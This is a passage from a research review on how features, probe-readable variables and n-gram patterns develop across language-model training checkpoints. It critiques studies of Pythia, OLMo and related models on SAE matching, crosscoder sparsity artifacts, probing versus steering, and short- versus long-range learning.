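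In BLOOM, the ten most important features for different languages overlapped more after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, even though accuracy was similar. The overlap was largest among languages in Latin script. Hindi shared mostly punctuation features with the others.

Calculating every effect by ablation would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated them from gradients. They then removed the top ten features one at a time and compared the actual damage at pairs of checkpoints. The relative effect predicted which checkpoint would be damaged more, with average rank correlations of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for the equivalent ratio of decoder norms. Norms are therefore a decent guide to when a feature matters, but measuring effects is better.

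### Matching features by when they fire

A third approach trains a separate SAE at each checkpoint and pairs features that fire on the same tokens. This works even if a feature's direction rotates between checkpoints, because a "dead end ahead" feature fires at the same cells regardless of its direction.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tracked features in four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M across seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They recorded every feature's activation on 20,000 tokens and computed the correlation between each feature at one checkpoint and each feature at the next. They then used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and kept the pairs that correlated at 0.5 or above. A chain of these pairs is a feature's lineage.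 The threshold is fairly loose, so a long chain could end with a feature quite unlike the first.

A lineage counted as persistent if it was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent lineages, 73% of which were present by step 1,000. Pythia-410M had 49, of which 59% were present by then. About a third of the persistent lineages were weakly active even at step 0, so training seems to have strengthened some patterns that the random weights already produced.

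Stecher and colleagues report that features emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Elsewhere in the paper, the 40-fold change is a fall in the birth rate *during* that first 1%, followed by a further tenfold fall. But they had no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so they couldn't have measured a fall within that period. Their event counts for Pythia-160M give yet another picture: about 1,288 births per step in the first 1,000 steps, 17 per step in the next 9,000, and 0.7 per step after that. (They count a new feature once for every token on which it fires.)

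Uneven spacing affects these rates too. If imperfect matching produced the same number of false births in every comparison between checkpoints, a 1,000-step gap would show 40 times as many births per step as a 40,000-step gap, even with no change in the network. The number of births per comparison also fell steeply, so the early turnover looks real, but the exact ratio of early to late rates is unreliable.

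Removing all 51 persistent features from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats, while removing 49 less persistent features of a similar kind raised it by 0.57. The confidence intervals overlap considerably. The gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, with increases of 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

Almost all of the damage in Pythia-160M came from 19 features that an automatic labeller had marked as hard to interpret, many of which responded to fragments of characters. Removing those 19 caused 0.91 nats of damage, though the confidence interval was very wide. Removing the other 32, which had sensible labels such as sentence openings and causal nouns, caused 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. A feature can therefore be interpretable and survive most of training without the network depending on it much. This weakens the case for using a stable, meaningful trajectory as evidence of a mechanism.

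Stecher and colleagues also found that firing patterns settle before directions do. At step 1,000, the persistent features already fired on much the same tokens as at the end, but their directions were largely unrelated to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the finished Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features.

They conclude that the rest of training calibrates the directions. But a shared rotation would give the same result. The directions at step 1,000 may have worked well in the network at that step, and stopped working only because later layers adapted to different ones. Aligning the two checkpoints before swapping the directions would help separate these explanations.

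### How a sparsity penalty can delay a feature

Many crosscoders use an *L1 penalty*, in which Ω is proportional to its input. This penalty can make a feature that two models share look as if only one of them has it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

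One cause is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature fires with coefficient 1 and has true strength *a* at some checkpoint. Ignoring all other features, the crosscoder chooses the norm *n* that minimises

(*a* − *n*)² + λ*n*

The solution is *n* = *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, true strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 become norms of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.8, so a feature that grows steadily from the start of training would seem to emerge late.

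The other cause is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in different models. Suppose a concept has a norm of 1 at both an early and a late checkpoint. One shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the L1 penalty, and so do two separate features, one for each checkpoint, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. On a plot of decoder norms, the separate features would look like one feature disappearing and another appearing.

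Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiple β of the feature that best fits each model's activations and took the ratio β_base / β_chat, which should be near 0 for a true chat-only feature and near 1 for a shared one. They also computed the ratio separately for what the crosscoder had reconstructed and what it had missed, to identify which problem was responsible. Most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only under the L1 penalty were not chat-only.

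Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the L1 penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch. Nothing then shrinks the norms directly, and a shared feature takes one of these places, while two separate features would take two. With BatchTopK, unlike with the L1 penalty, the norms could also be used to identify features that affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and measured how much closer its predictions came to the chat model's. Over the first few words of a response, adding the half of the features that looked most chat-specific by their norms closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%.

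Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, so shrinkage could distort their results even though they measured effects instead of norms. If shrinkage sets a feature's norm to zero at an early checkpoint, setting its coefficient to zero there changes nothing, so its indirect effect is also zero. The Relative Indirect Effect would then show the feature gaining importance later, even if the model had used it all along. Their ablations can't detect this error because they use the same crosscoder. The shift towards grammatical categories may well be real, but results from a crosscoder with BatchTopK would be stronger evidence for it.

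Ge and colleagues used a different penalty that levels off for strong activations. For weak ones it is still roughly proportional to the norm, so it could delay the apparent start of a feature. They also found that the crosscoder had split a few concepts over time. Three features in Pythia-160M responded to long repeated passages, but each existed only during its own part of training. After step 2,000, nearly every checkpoint had exactly one feature for this concept. The total number of such features grew with the size of the dictionary, so the number of "births" depended on a setting of the crosscoder. Some of the late features for repeated sequences in Pythia-6.9B may also have been replacements for earlier ones.

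Normalisation can also change when a feature appears to emerge. Ge and colleagues scaled the activations at every checkpoint to the same average length. In GPT-2, signals that encode a token's position dominate the activations at step 0, so scaling made the other features look weaker than they were. Those features then seemed to grow as the position signals became less dominant.

Even without these problems, a crosscoder cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has started firing on different inputs. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem.

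### Dictionaries that change between seeds

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points share only some of their features, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2. This matters most for studies that train a new SAE at every checkpoint, because a feature that is still in the model can seem to disappear if the next SAE doesn't learn it.

Differences in method may explain why two studies of Pythia-160M give such different impressions. Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features last for most of training, while Stecher and colleagues found 51 persistent lineages in a model with 2,408 active features at the end. Ge and colleagues used crosscoders, which favour continuity because all checkpoints share one set of coefficients, whereas the separate SAEs used by Stecher and colleagues favour turnover. Each SAE was also trained on at most about 256,000 activations,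 compared with 800 million tokens for the crosscoders, which probably made its features less reproducible. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other random starting points, the number of persistent features varied by no more than 12%, but similar totals do not show that the same features persisted.

An SAE can also fail at one stage of training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept improving. The layer's activations had concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and by the end, replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. The layer had changed, but the count of dead features mostly reflected the SAE's failure to represent the new activations.

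To measure how much turnover comes from the method, a researcher could train two SAEs with different seeds on the *same* checkpoint and match their features as if they came from different checkpoints. Any feature that seemed to appear or disappear between them would be a false change, so only turnover above that level would be evidence of change in the network. For networks as small as HRM and TRM, this control would need little compute beyond that already used to follow their features through training.

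## When a readable variable begins to affect the output

The direction of a maze's exit may be readable even in an untrained solver, but this information will affect the solver's moves only once training connects it to them. Probe accuracy would then be flat from step 0, while the effect of altering the information would start near zero and rise. A researcher who plotted only probe accuracy would not see the mechanism form.

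*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured both curves across the Pythia suite and concluded that variables become readable before they begin to affect the output, but the data support only a narrower claim.

### Three curves for each model

Xun used six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at training steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. Xun tested each of these 48 checkpoints on four families of tasks in which every prompt has a designated answer. One family tests only the basic contrast between answers. The others add distracting cues, a conflict between the answer and what the model would otherwise predict, or a related but wrong pattern.

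Xun then measured three quantities:

- *Internal readability* is how well a logistic probe predicts the target variable from the activation *a* at one layer. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- *Behavioural readability* needs no probe. The answer score *s* is the model's logit (its raw score) for the designated answer minus the highest logit among all other tokens. Xun computes how well *s* itself predicts the variable, again as an AUROC.
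- *Causal efficacy* is the effect of steering along the probe's direction *ŵ*, scaled to length 1. Xun replaces *a* with *a* + λ*ŵ* and records the average change in the answer score, *e*(λ).

For comparison, Xun made edits of the same length at the same place along random directions, which gives

*z* = (*e* − mean random effect) / (standard deviation of random effects)

A *z* between −2 and 2 counts as no effect. Xun fixed the tasks, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the data.

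The probes scored at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers took much longer to reflect the variable, as their behavioural AUROC shows:

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
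| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

Xun says this development happens later in larger models. The 12B model did develop later than the 6.9B model, but the 6.9B model was ahead of the 2.8B model at step 32,000, and the 1B model never developed much.

Steering had no detectable effect at 43 of the 48 checkpoints. At four others it pushed the output away from the right answer: the 410M model at step 2,000, the 2.8B model at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the 12B model at step 2,000. It helped only once, in the 12B model at step 8,000 (*z* = 2.49), and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

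Xun registered two hypotheses, and the data settled neither. The first was that the onset of control shifts with model size, but the slope was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second was that progress through a set of milestones follows a consistent trend over training. Three model sizes showed such a trend and three did not, so there was no majority. One of the three trends barely qualified, because its confidence interval excluded zero by only 5.8 × 10⁻¹². Xun's explanation, which seems right, is that no single onset can describe three curves with different schedules.

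The same pattern appeared, more faintly, in a replication on two sizes of OLMo 2. Xun called this replication "weak", having decided in advance to use that label for any replication with fewer than three sizes.

### Readable by step 1,000, but since when?

Xun's earliest checkpoint is step 1,000, so the saturated probes can't show that training made the variable readable. It might already have been readable from the prompt's words in a randomly initialized network, as bracket nesting depth largely was in Pythia-1B.

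He and colleagues did include a step-0 probe. They tested whether a probe could tell from a model's last internal state that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural, and whether the model prefers "are" to "is". In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's preference for the correct verb was still at chance. The same gap appeared in every agreement task where the probe started near chance at step 0, so training created the readable variable in these cases.

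They also explain that such a gap can arise because a probe can use any direction in the activations, whereas the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends only on the activations along one direction, the difference between two rows of its output matrix. Until the activations separate singular from plural along that direction, the information is present but does not affect the choice.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found a similar result in small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and multiplication. Probes could extract the right token before the models could produce it. This is good evidence that a variable can be readable before it shows in behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can be readable before it affects the output, because altering it might already shift the logits slightly while accuracy remains at chance.

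Xun's evidence that variables become readable before they affect the output is weaker than it appears. All 11 cases in one analysis followed that order, but Xun defines them as cases whose milestones occur in a standard order, and the full grid has 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family. Steering also had no significant positive effect at the final checkpoint of any model size. The variables were readable, but steering along the tested direction never reliably changed the output, so the study has no start time for a causal effect and cannot calculate a lag.

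### How hard the edit pushes

Xun proposes a mechanism for the missing effect. *Headroom*, written *C*, is the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction. In the 12B model it grew 57-fold, from 0.038 to 2.16. *Write-in* is the effect of a unit edit divided by headroom, *e*(1)/*C*, and it was about 0.11% at the end of training. Xun concludes that as training continues, the network writes the variable more strongly into its activations, but the output depends on it less.

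The ratio can't support the second half of that claim. If the effect of the edit stayed at 0.002 throughout training, write-in would still fall from 5.3% to 0.09% because headroom grew. The Relative Indirect Effect of Bayazit and colleagues avoids this problem by dividing a feature's effects by the same total at every checkpoint. Xun also reports write-in only for the final checkpoints of the three largest models, which is not enough to draw a trajectory.

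Headroom growth also changes the relative size of the edit. In the 12B model, an edit of length 1 is 26 times the typical component at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. The largest effect anywhere on the grid was 0.016 logits. Random edits typically moved the answer score by 0.029 in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model, and Xun treats effects below this noise floor as unresolved. By that rule, the results for these two models, the largest tested, are unresolved at all 16 checkpoints, including the one positive result.

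Xun's main reply is that the dose-response curves are flat, with stronger edits having no more effect than weaker ones at any strength tested. This is the right test, but how much it shows depends on how strong the edits were, and Xun does not list the strengths. Matching the random edits for length doesn't solve this problem, because if every edit is too weak, the probe direction and the random directions will appear to have equally little effect.

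Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, made each edit half as long as the activation itself. Their prompts list six pairs, such as a lock and the task assigned to it, and then ask for one of the tasks. When the model chose wrongly, they pushed its activation from the wrong answer towards the correct one, using directions built from a probe's weights. The table gives the share of errors that this repaired:

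| Model and step | Probe-based direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, step 1,000 | 3% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 8,000 | 80% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 143,000 | 89% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 1,000 | 13% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 8,000 | 46% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 143,000 | 87% | 8% |

So directions found by probes can come to have a strong effect on the output during Pythia's training, at least on this task and with edits of this size. The rise may partly reflect better directions, since the probes were much less accurate early on. The layer also varied between checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha add that a successful repair doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction. In a separate analysis of Pythia-1.4B, they found no detectable difference between when the pairing became readable and when the model's answers began to improve, although the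 pairing was already readable at their first checkpoint.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already tracked how steering develops in a model called CrystalCoder, although Xun presents this as previously unmeasured. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, even though prompting could make the model express anger earlier. The researchers extracted a new direction at every checkpoint and used the same scaling factor throughout, so poor early directions or growing activations could explain some of the delay here too.

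### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

Even a strong edit may fail because the best direction for reading a variable need not be the best one for changing it. For example, a maze solver's activation might have two entries, both higher by 1 on average when the exit lies to the east. Apart from this difference, the first entry has a variance of 0.01 and the second has a variance of 1.

A standard probe uses the direction *w* ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations and Σ is the covariance within each class. Here Δμ = (1, 1), so *w* ∝ (100, 1), which is almost entirely the first entry. This probe separates the classes almost perfectly. But if later layers use only the second entry, a push of length 1 along the probe direction changes what they receive by 0.01, while an equal push along Δμ changes it by 0.71.

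*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models. It scaled each edit so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to Δμ as the best probing directions.

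A probe can read a variable accurately but be much less effective for steering the output. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-70B, steering along the direction of a probe with a perfect AUROC reduced average tool use to 1.235, compared with 1.680 for a random direction and 0.235 for the mean-difference direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that restricting probes to directions with a large downstream effect made them much better for steering, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

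Some unmodified probe directions do affect a model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing one changed behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Others appear to have as little effect as the probe directions in HRM. Xun's result therefore can't hold for all probes, and it is little evidence about whether the network uses the *variable*. By the end of training, the 2.8B model's answer score predicted the variable with an AUROC of 0.968, so the information was reaching the output by some route, even though steering along the probe direction had no detectable effect.

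*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives an example of such a route. It studies small transformers that predict closing brackets. Probes can read the nesting depth from their activations, but removing the depth directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on the harder tasks, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point. Further interventions on the attention layer suggested that the depth directions help determine where attention goes, so an analyst who relied on the first ablation alone would have dismissed information that the mechanism probably uses.

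Xun accepts that a null result does not rule out steering. The simple edit directly tests a narrower point, the common assumption that a direction good for reading is also good for writing. The study is a useful warning against that assumption.

### Early edits that backfire

With 48 checkpoints, about two values of *z* should fall outside the null band by chance. The single positive result could easily be one of them, as Xun acknowledges. The early negative results look more credible because all 12 values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are below zero, including those too small to be significant. From step 4,000 on, the signs are mixed.

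An effect may also change sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the name-completion task that Tigges and colleagues traced, where "Mary" is right and the repeated "John" is wrong. Early in training, Pythia-160M prefers "John". At step 2,000, replacing the activation at the second "John" with a random vector increased the preference for "Mary" by 0.92 logits. At the end of training, the same replacement reduced it by 4.13 logits.

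This seems to happen because the attention heads that copy the repeated name develop before the head that suppresses it. Xun used different tasks, so this is only a possible parallel. But it shows that a causal trajectory needs to include the sign of the effect. The effect has to cross zero between these two checkpoints, and an important activation could look irrelevant near that crossing.

### Different steps, identical weights

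Before running the experiments, Xun computed a hash of every weight file, a short fingerprint that is the same for files with identical contents. Some public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B had different step labels but identical weights. Xun discarded the affected files and used an unaffected version of the model instead. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded the 2.8B model because of the duplicates.

In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, Li (2026) audited the standard version of Pythia 2.8b, which was trained on data with duplicates, and found two faults. In two of the file formats, all the checkpoints have identical weights. In a third, each checkpoint is a copy of the *deduplicated* model's checkpoint from the same step. Li reports that EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, is fixing the files.

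The first fault would make the trajectory of any measurement perfectly flat, which would count against a real mechanism under Miyanishi and Morimura's test. The second is harder to notice because the curve would look normal but belong to another model. Checking that the hashes differ between steps catches only the first fault, so researchers also need to compare hashes across models.

### Readability or intervention as the signature

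When a signature is defined by readability, a curve that rises from chance at step 0 shows when the information became available. The network may not use that information until much later. If the curve is high from the start, it can't show when the mechanism developed.

A signature defined by intervention addresses mechanism more directly, but its trajectory across checkpoints depends on the edit. Researchers should scale edits to the activations at each checkpoint, report the strengths, and try the mean difference as well as the probe direction. For interaction locality, they should also measure the change in the solver's answer, because a disturbance can spread without changing any move in the maze. The same patching runs could record this change and show when the disturbed information starts to affect the output.

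## Whether short-range patterns are learned before long-range ones

Miyanishi and Morimura ask whether a puzzle solver learns local moves before global planning. The closest evidence comes from several groups that tracked language models from the start of training as they learned to use more of the preceding text. These studies find that short-range patterns are learned before long-range ones, but most use "local" in a different sense than Miyanishi and Morimura do.

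### Three meanings of "local"

In research on language models, a local pattern usually involves only the last few tokens. For Miyanishi and Morimura, it involves positions close together in the puzzle. Other researchers ask whether networks first learn simple statistics, such as how often each token occurs, and only later learn statistics that combine many tokens.

In a maze of 30 by 30 cells written out row by row, the cell directly below the current one is one step away in the maze but 30 positions later in the sequence. A cell two places to the right, behind a wall, is close in the sequence but may be 50 steps away along the path. A tendency for the exit to be in the corner opposite the start is a simple statistic because it relates only two cells, even though it spans the whole maze. Whether a cell is a dead end depends on all four of its neighbours together. A network that learned simple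 statistics first might therefore learn something about the exit before it could recognise a dead end.

Most of the evidence from language concerns *n-grams*, sequences of *n* consecutive tokens. A unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency, a bigram model uses the token before it, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. Longer n-grams reach further back and also combine more tokens, so we can't tell from the order in which a model learns them whether distance or complexity determines that order.

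### From single tokens to phrases

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of 124 million parameters and saved 222 checkpoints of each. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 they mostly produced coherent sentences. The probabilities the models gave to real text also followed this course, and were most similar to a unigram model's around step 1,000, then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order.

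Models of many sizes and architectures learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found this order across 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some were Mamba and RWKV models, which don't use a transformer's attention, so attention can't be the cause. Larger models also moved further away from low-order n-grams as training continued. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself produce this order. However, they tested n-grams only up to length five, so their results don't cover patterns longer than a short phrase.

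These results are correlations between predictions. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead generated sequences with the same unigram or bigram frequencies as Pythia's training data but no other structure, and measured how well each Pythia checkpoint predicted them. The loss reached an early minimum on the unigram text first and then on the bigram text, both between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024, presumably because the models' predictions had begun to depend on structure that this text lacked.

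Later in training, the losses fell again in the larger models, apparently because in-context learning let them pick up the unusual statistics from the sequence itself. The same loss can therefore come from different computations at different checkpoints. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge this problem for their own curves.

One of Michaelov and colleagues' results suggests that simplicity matters more than distance. They measured how similar each word's meaning was to the average meaning of all the words before it. This average ignores word order and gives distant words the same weight as near ones. The influence of this similarity on the models' predictions grew during the unigram phase, before the influence of 5-grams did, even after they controlled for both kinds of n-gram. But the contexts were single sentences, so "distant" means only several words away, and they did not intervene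 on the models to test whether they use such an average.

### A bigram predictor that stays in the network

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a bigram computation inside models whose predictions no longer resemble bigrams. They froze the model's weights, gave each one a multiplier between 0 and 1, and trained only the multipliers, rewarding predictions that matched bigram probabilities and penalising the number of weights kept. During training they gradually forced each multiplier towards 0 or 1, which left a small set of the original weights and set the rest to zero.

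About 10 million weights were enough to imitate a bigram model as well as the method allowed, whatever the size of the full network. Much smaller sets did nearly as well. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork of under two million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, had a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions. The largest share of its weights was in the first layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. This makes sense because a bigram prediction requires only the current token.

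Removing the subnetwork from the finished model damaged predictions about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork chosen to preserve the model's own predictions. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

Chang and Bergen also repeated the search at earlier checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the subnetwork imitated bigrams best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had most resembled them. The subnetwork was still present at the end of training but was less compact. With 500,000 weights, the correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. So the model kept improving a short-range computation after its predictions had begun to look less like bigrams, and later computations seem to have built on it.

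The search can account for part of this. Chang and Bergen found a weaker bigram subnetwork at step 0, also concentrated in the first MLP. Choosing among hundreds of millions of random weights is a form of training, so the subnetwork's location is poor evidence of what the original training did. The higher correlations later in training and the damage from removing the subnetwork are much better evidence.

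### Why simple patterns might come first

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers first rely on the means and covariances of their inputs and use more complicated statistics only later. They named this tendency the *distributional simplicity bias*.

Belrose and colleagues give an intuitive argument for the bias. They write the average loss as a sum in which term *k* is a statistic that combines *k* input variables, multiplied by the network's sensitivity to that statistic and divided by *k*!. The factorial makes the high-order terms tiny in an untrained network, so training can initially reduce the loss most through the low-order ones. They also prove that, for text, n-gram frequencies are statistics of this kind.

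The argument concerns how many tokens a statistic combines, not how far apart they are. "The" followed by any word and then "dog" is as simple in this sense as "the dog", because both patterns combine two tokens. Belrose and colleagues include such gapped patterns in their theorem but left them out of their experiments to save memory. Testing gapped patterns would have helped to separate simplicity from range.

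Saphra and Lopez (2020) studied distance more directly in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, using an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Such networks learn a word's part of speech much earlier than a document's topic. In a related paper, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), they consider several explanations for this order. Long-range connections such as "either … or" are rarer and less consistent than short ones. Frequent short patterns may also dominate the weight updates and slow the learning of longer ones. Or the network may need to learn short patterns first because it builds the long ones from them.

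Saphra and Lopez tested the last explanation on artificial data, controlling how often the long-range rule appeared and how consistent it was. Networks that had learned the rule around familiar phrases predicted the closing word poorly when the phrase in between was unfamiliar. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the short phrase serves as a scaffold for the long-range rule. The result shows that the long-range connection depended on the short phrase, but a network that had memorised the phrase together with its frame would fail in the same way.

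### How much data a distant connection needs

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, give an explanation based on distance itself. Suppose a researcher estimates from *P* examples how strongly one token predicts another *t* positions later. Chance coincidences produce apparent correlations of a size proportional to 1/√*P*, so a real correlation is detectable only if it is larger than that. In text, correlations weaken with distance, roughly as *t*^(−β). Setting the two equal gives the longest usable distance:

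*t*\* ∝ *P*^(1/(2β))

Cagnetta and Wyart argue that a network faces the same limit, so its usable context grows with its training set.

They worked this out exactly for an artificial language. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which a randomly chosen rule replaces with *s* new symbols. The same happens to each of those, and so on down to the visible tokens. Neighbouring tokens can come from the same parent symbol, while distant ones share only a remote ancestor. Each extra level between them adds random choices that weaken the correlation. With *v* possible symbols and *m* rules for each, the number of examples needed to detect correlations through ℓ levels is

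*P*[ℓ] = *v m*^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − *m*/*v*^(*s*−1))

and the model can then use the previous *s*^ℓ − 1 tokens. For *v* = 32, *m* = 8 and *s* = 2, the denominator is 0.75, and the formula gives:

| Levels | Usable preceding tokens | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 341 |
| 2 | 3 | about 21,800 |
| 3 | 7 | about 1.4 million |

Each further level requires 64 times as much data. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on this language, the loss fell in steps at training set sizes near the predicted ones. In convolutional networks, they also found that once the training set passed a threshold, deeper layers responded to the hidden symbol and no longer to the particular tokens that expressed it.

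Real text doesn't have such clean levels, but the scaling argument still seems to work. Cagnetta and Wyart measured a β of about 1.4 for Shakespeare's plays at the character level, so doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues extended the test to ordinary tokens. They measured β at 0.88 for simple children's stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia articles, so doubling the context would take about 3.4 and 3.7 times as much text, respectively. They then trained transformers on different amounts of text and plotted a separate learning curve for each context length *n*. The curves nearly coincided after they divided the amount of data by *n*^(2β) and rescaled the loss.

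This is good evidence that the statistics of the data determine how quickly models learn longer-range patterns, at least over the few tens of tokens that the training sets could support. The limit these statistics imply is probably not absolute, since convolutional networks can exceed it on artificial languages.

The theory is harder to apply to a puzzle solver. The experiments compare networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas a training trajectory consists of checkpoints of one network. Later checkpoints resemble networks trained on more data when every training step uses new text. But Wang and colleagues trained HRM on only 1,000 mazes, repeated many times, and repetition doesn't reduce the sampling noise.

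Correlations in puzzles also don't always weaken with distance. Two cells in the same row of a solved Sudoku always differ, whether they are adjacent or eight columns apart, and so do two cells in the same box. These pairs are equally correlated, so the theory doesn't predict that a solver will learn the box rule before the row rule. There is a stronger reason to expect local patterns to be learned first in mazes, because the network sees far more examples of a legal step than of a good route. A thousand mazes contain over 100,000 path steps but only 1,000 complete routes.

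### Does the usable context grow during training?

A few studies have measured the range of the patterns a model learns during a single training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) tracked a model's loss at each position in a text and found that the model learned short-range correlations before longer-range ones.

In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well models retrieved information from longer texts as training progressed. They trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each and tested them every 10 billion tokens. For each test, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it until the model could no longer retrieve at least two. Both models began to succeed after about 50 billion training tokens, and the length they could handle then grew. The model trained on windows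 of 4,000 tokens reached a usable length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens. The model trained on windows of 2,000 needed about a trillion to reach the same length.

The explanation seems to be how often the models saw each distance during training. A window of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair at the maximum distance. Both models could handle 1,280 tokens once they had seen pairs at that distance about 100 billion times. An and colleagues then replaced the position codes for rare distances with those for common ones in trained models. This raised retrieval scores by an average of 18 points across seven models without further training. The models could evidently retrieve the information already but had too little training on the codes for long distances, so usable range can grow late even when the mechanism is already in place.

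Attention distance may show the range of patterns a network uses, but it could easily mislead when tracked over training. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, computed a head's *mean attention distance*, the average number of tokens between the current token and those it attends to, weighted by attention. If a head at position 1,000 gives half its attention to the previous token and half to the first token of the text, its mean distance is 500, even if it gets nothing useful from the first token. Heavy attention to a token that provides little useful information, called an attention sink, becomes common during training, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) suggests that these sinks also sharpen as training continues. Vig and Belinkov filtered out attention to the first token, and a study of checkpoints would have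 to do the same.

In the clearest measurement of attention by distance, attention became more local during training. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, gave GPT-2 models a random list of 500 tokens followed by the same list again, and studied heads that behave like induction heads. Before training, these heads had no preference for recent tokens. The preference grew until about iteration 3,000 of 4,000. This result covers only selected heads on artificial lists.

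Other changes affect only a few heads. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked attention to the relevant context while a model learned several grammar rules. Attention increased in some layers and stayed flat or fell in others. The largest increase for agreement between determiners and nouns came in an early layer, while the largest increases for agreement between subjects and verbs came in later layers. An average over the whole network would hide most of these differences.

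### Longer-range predictions without wider causal reach

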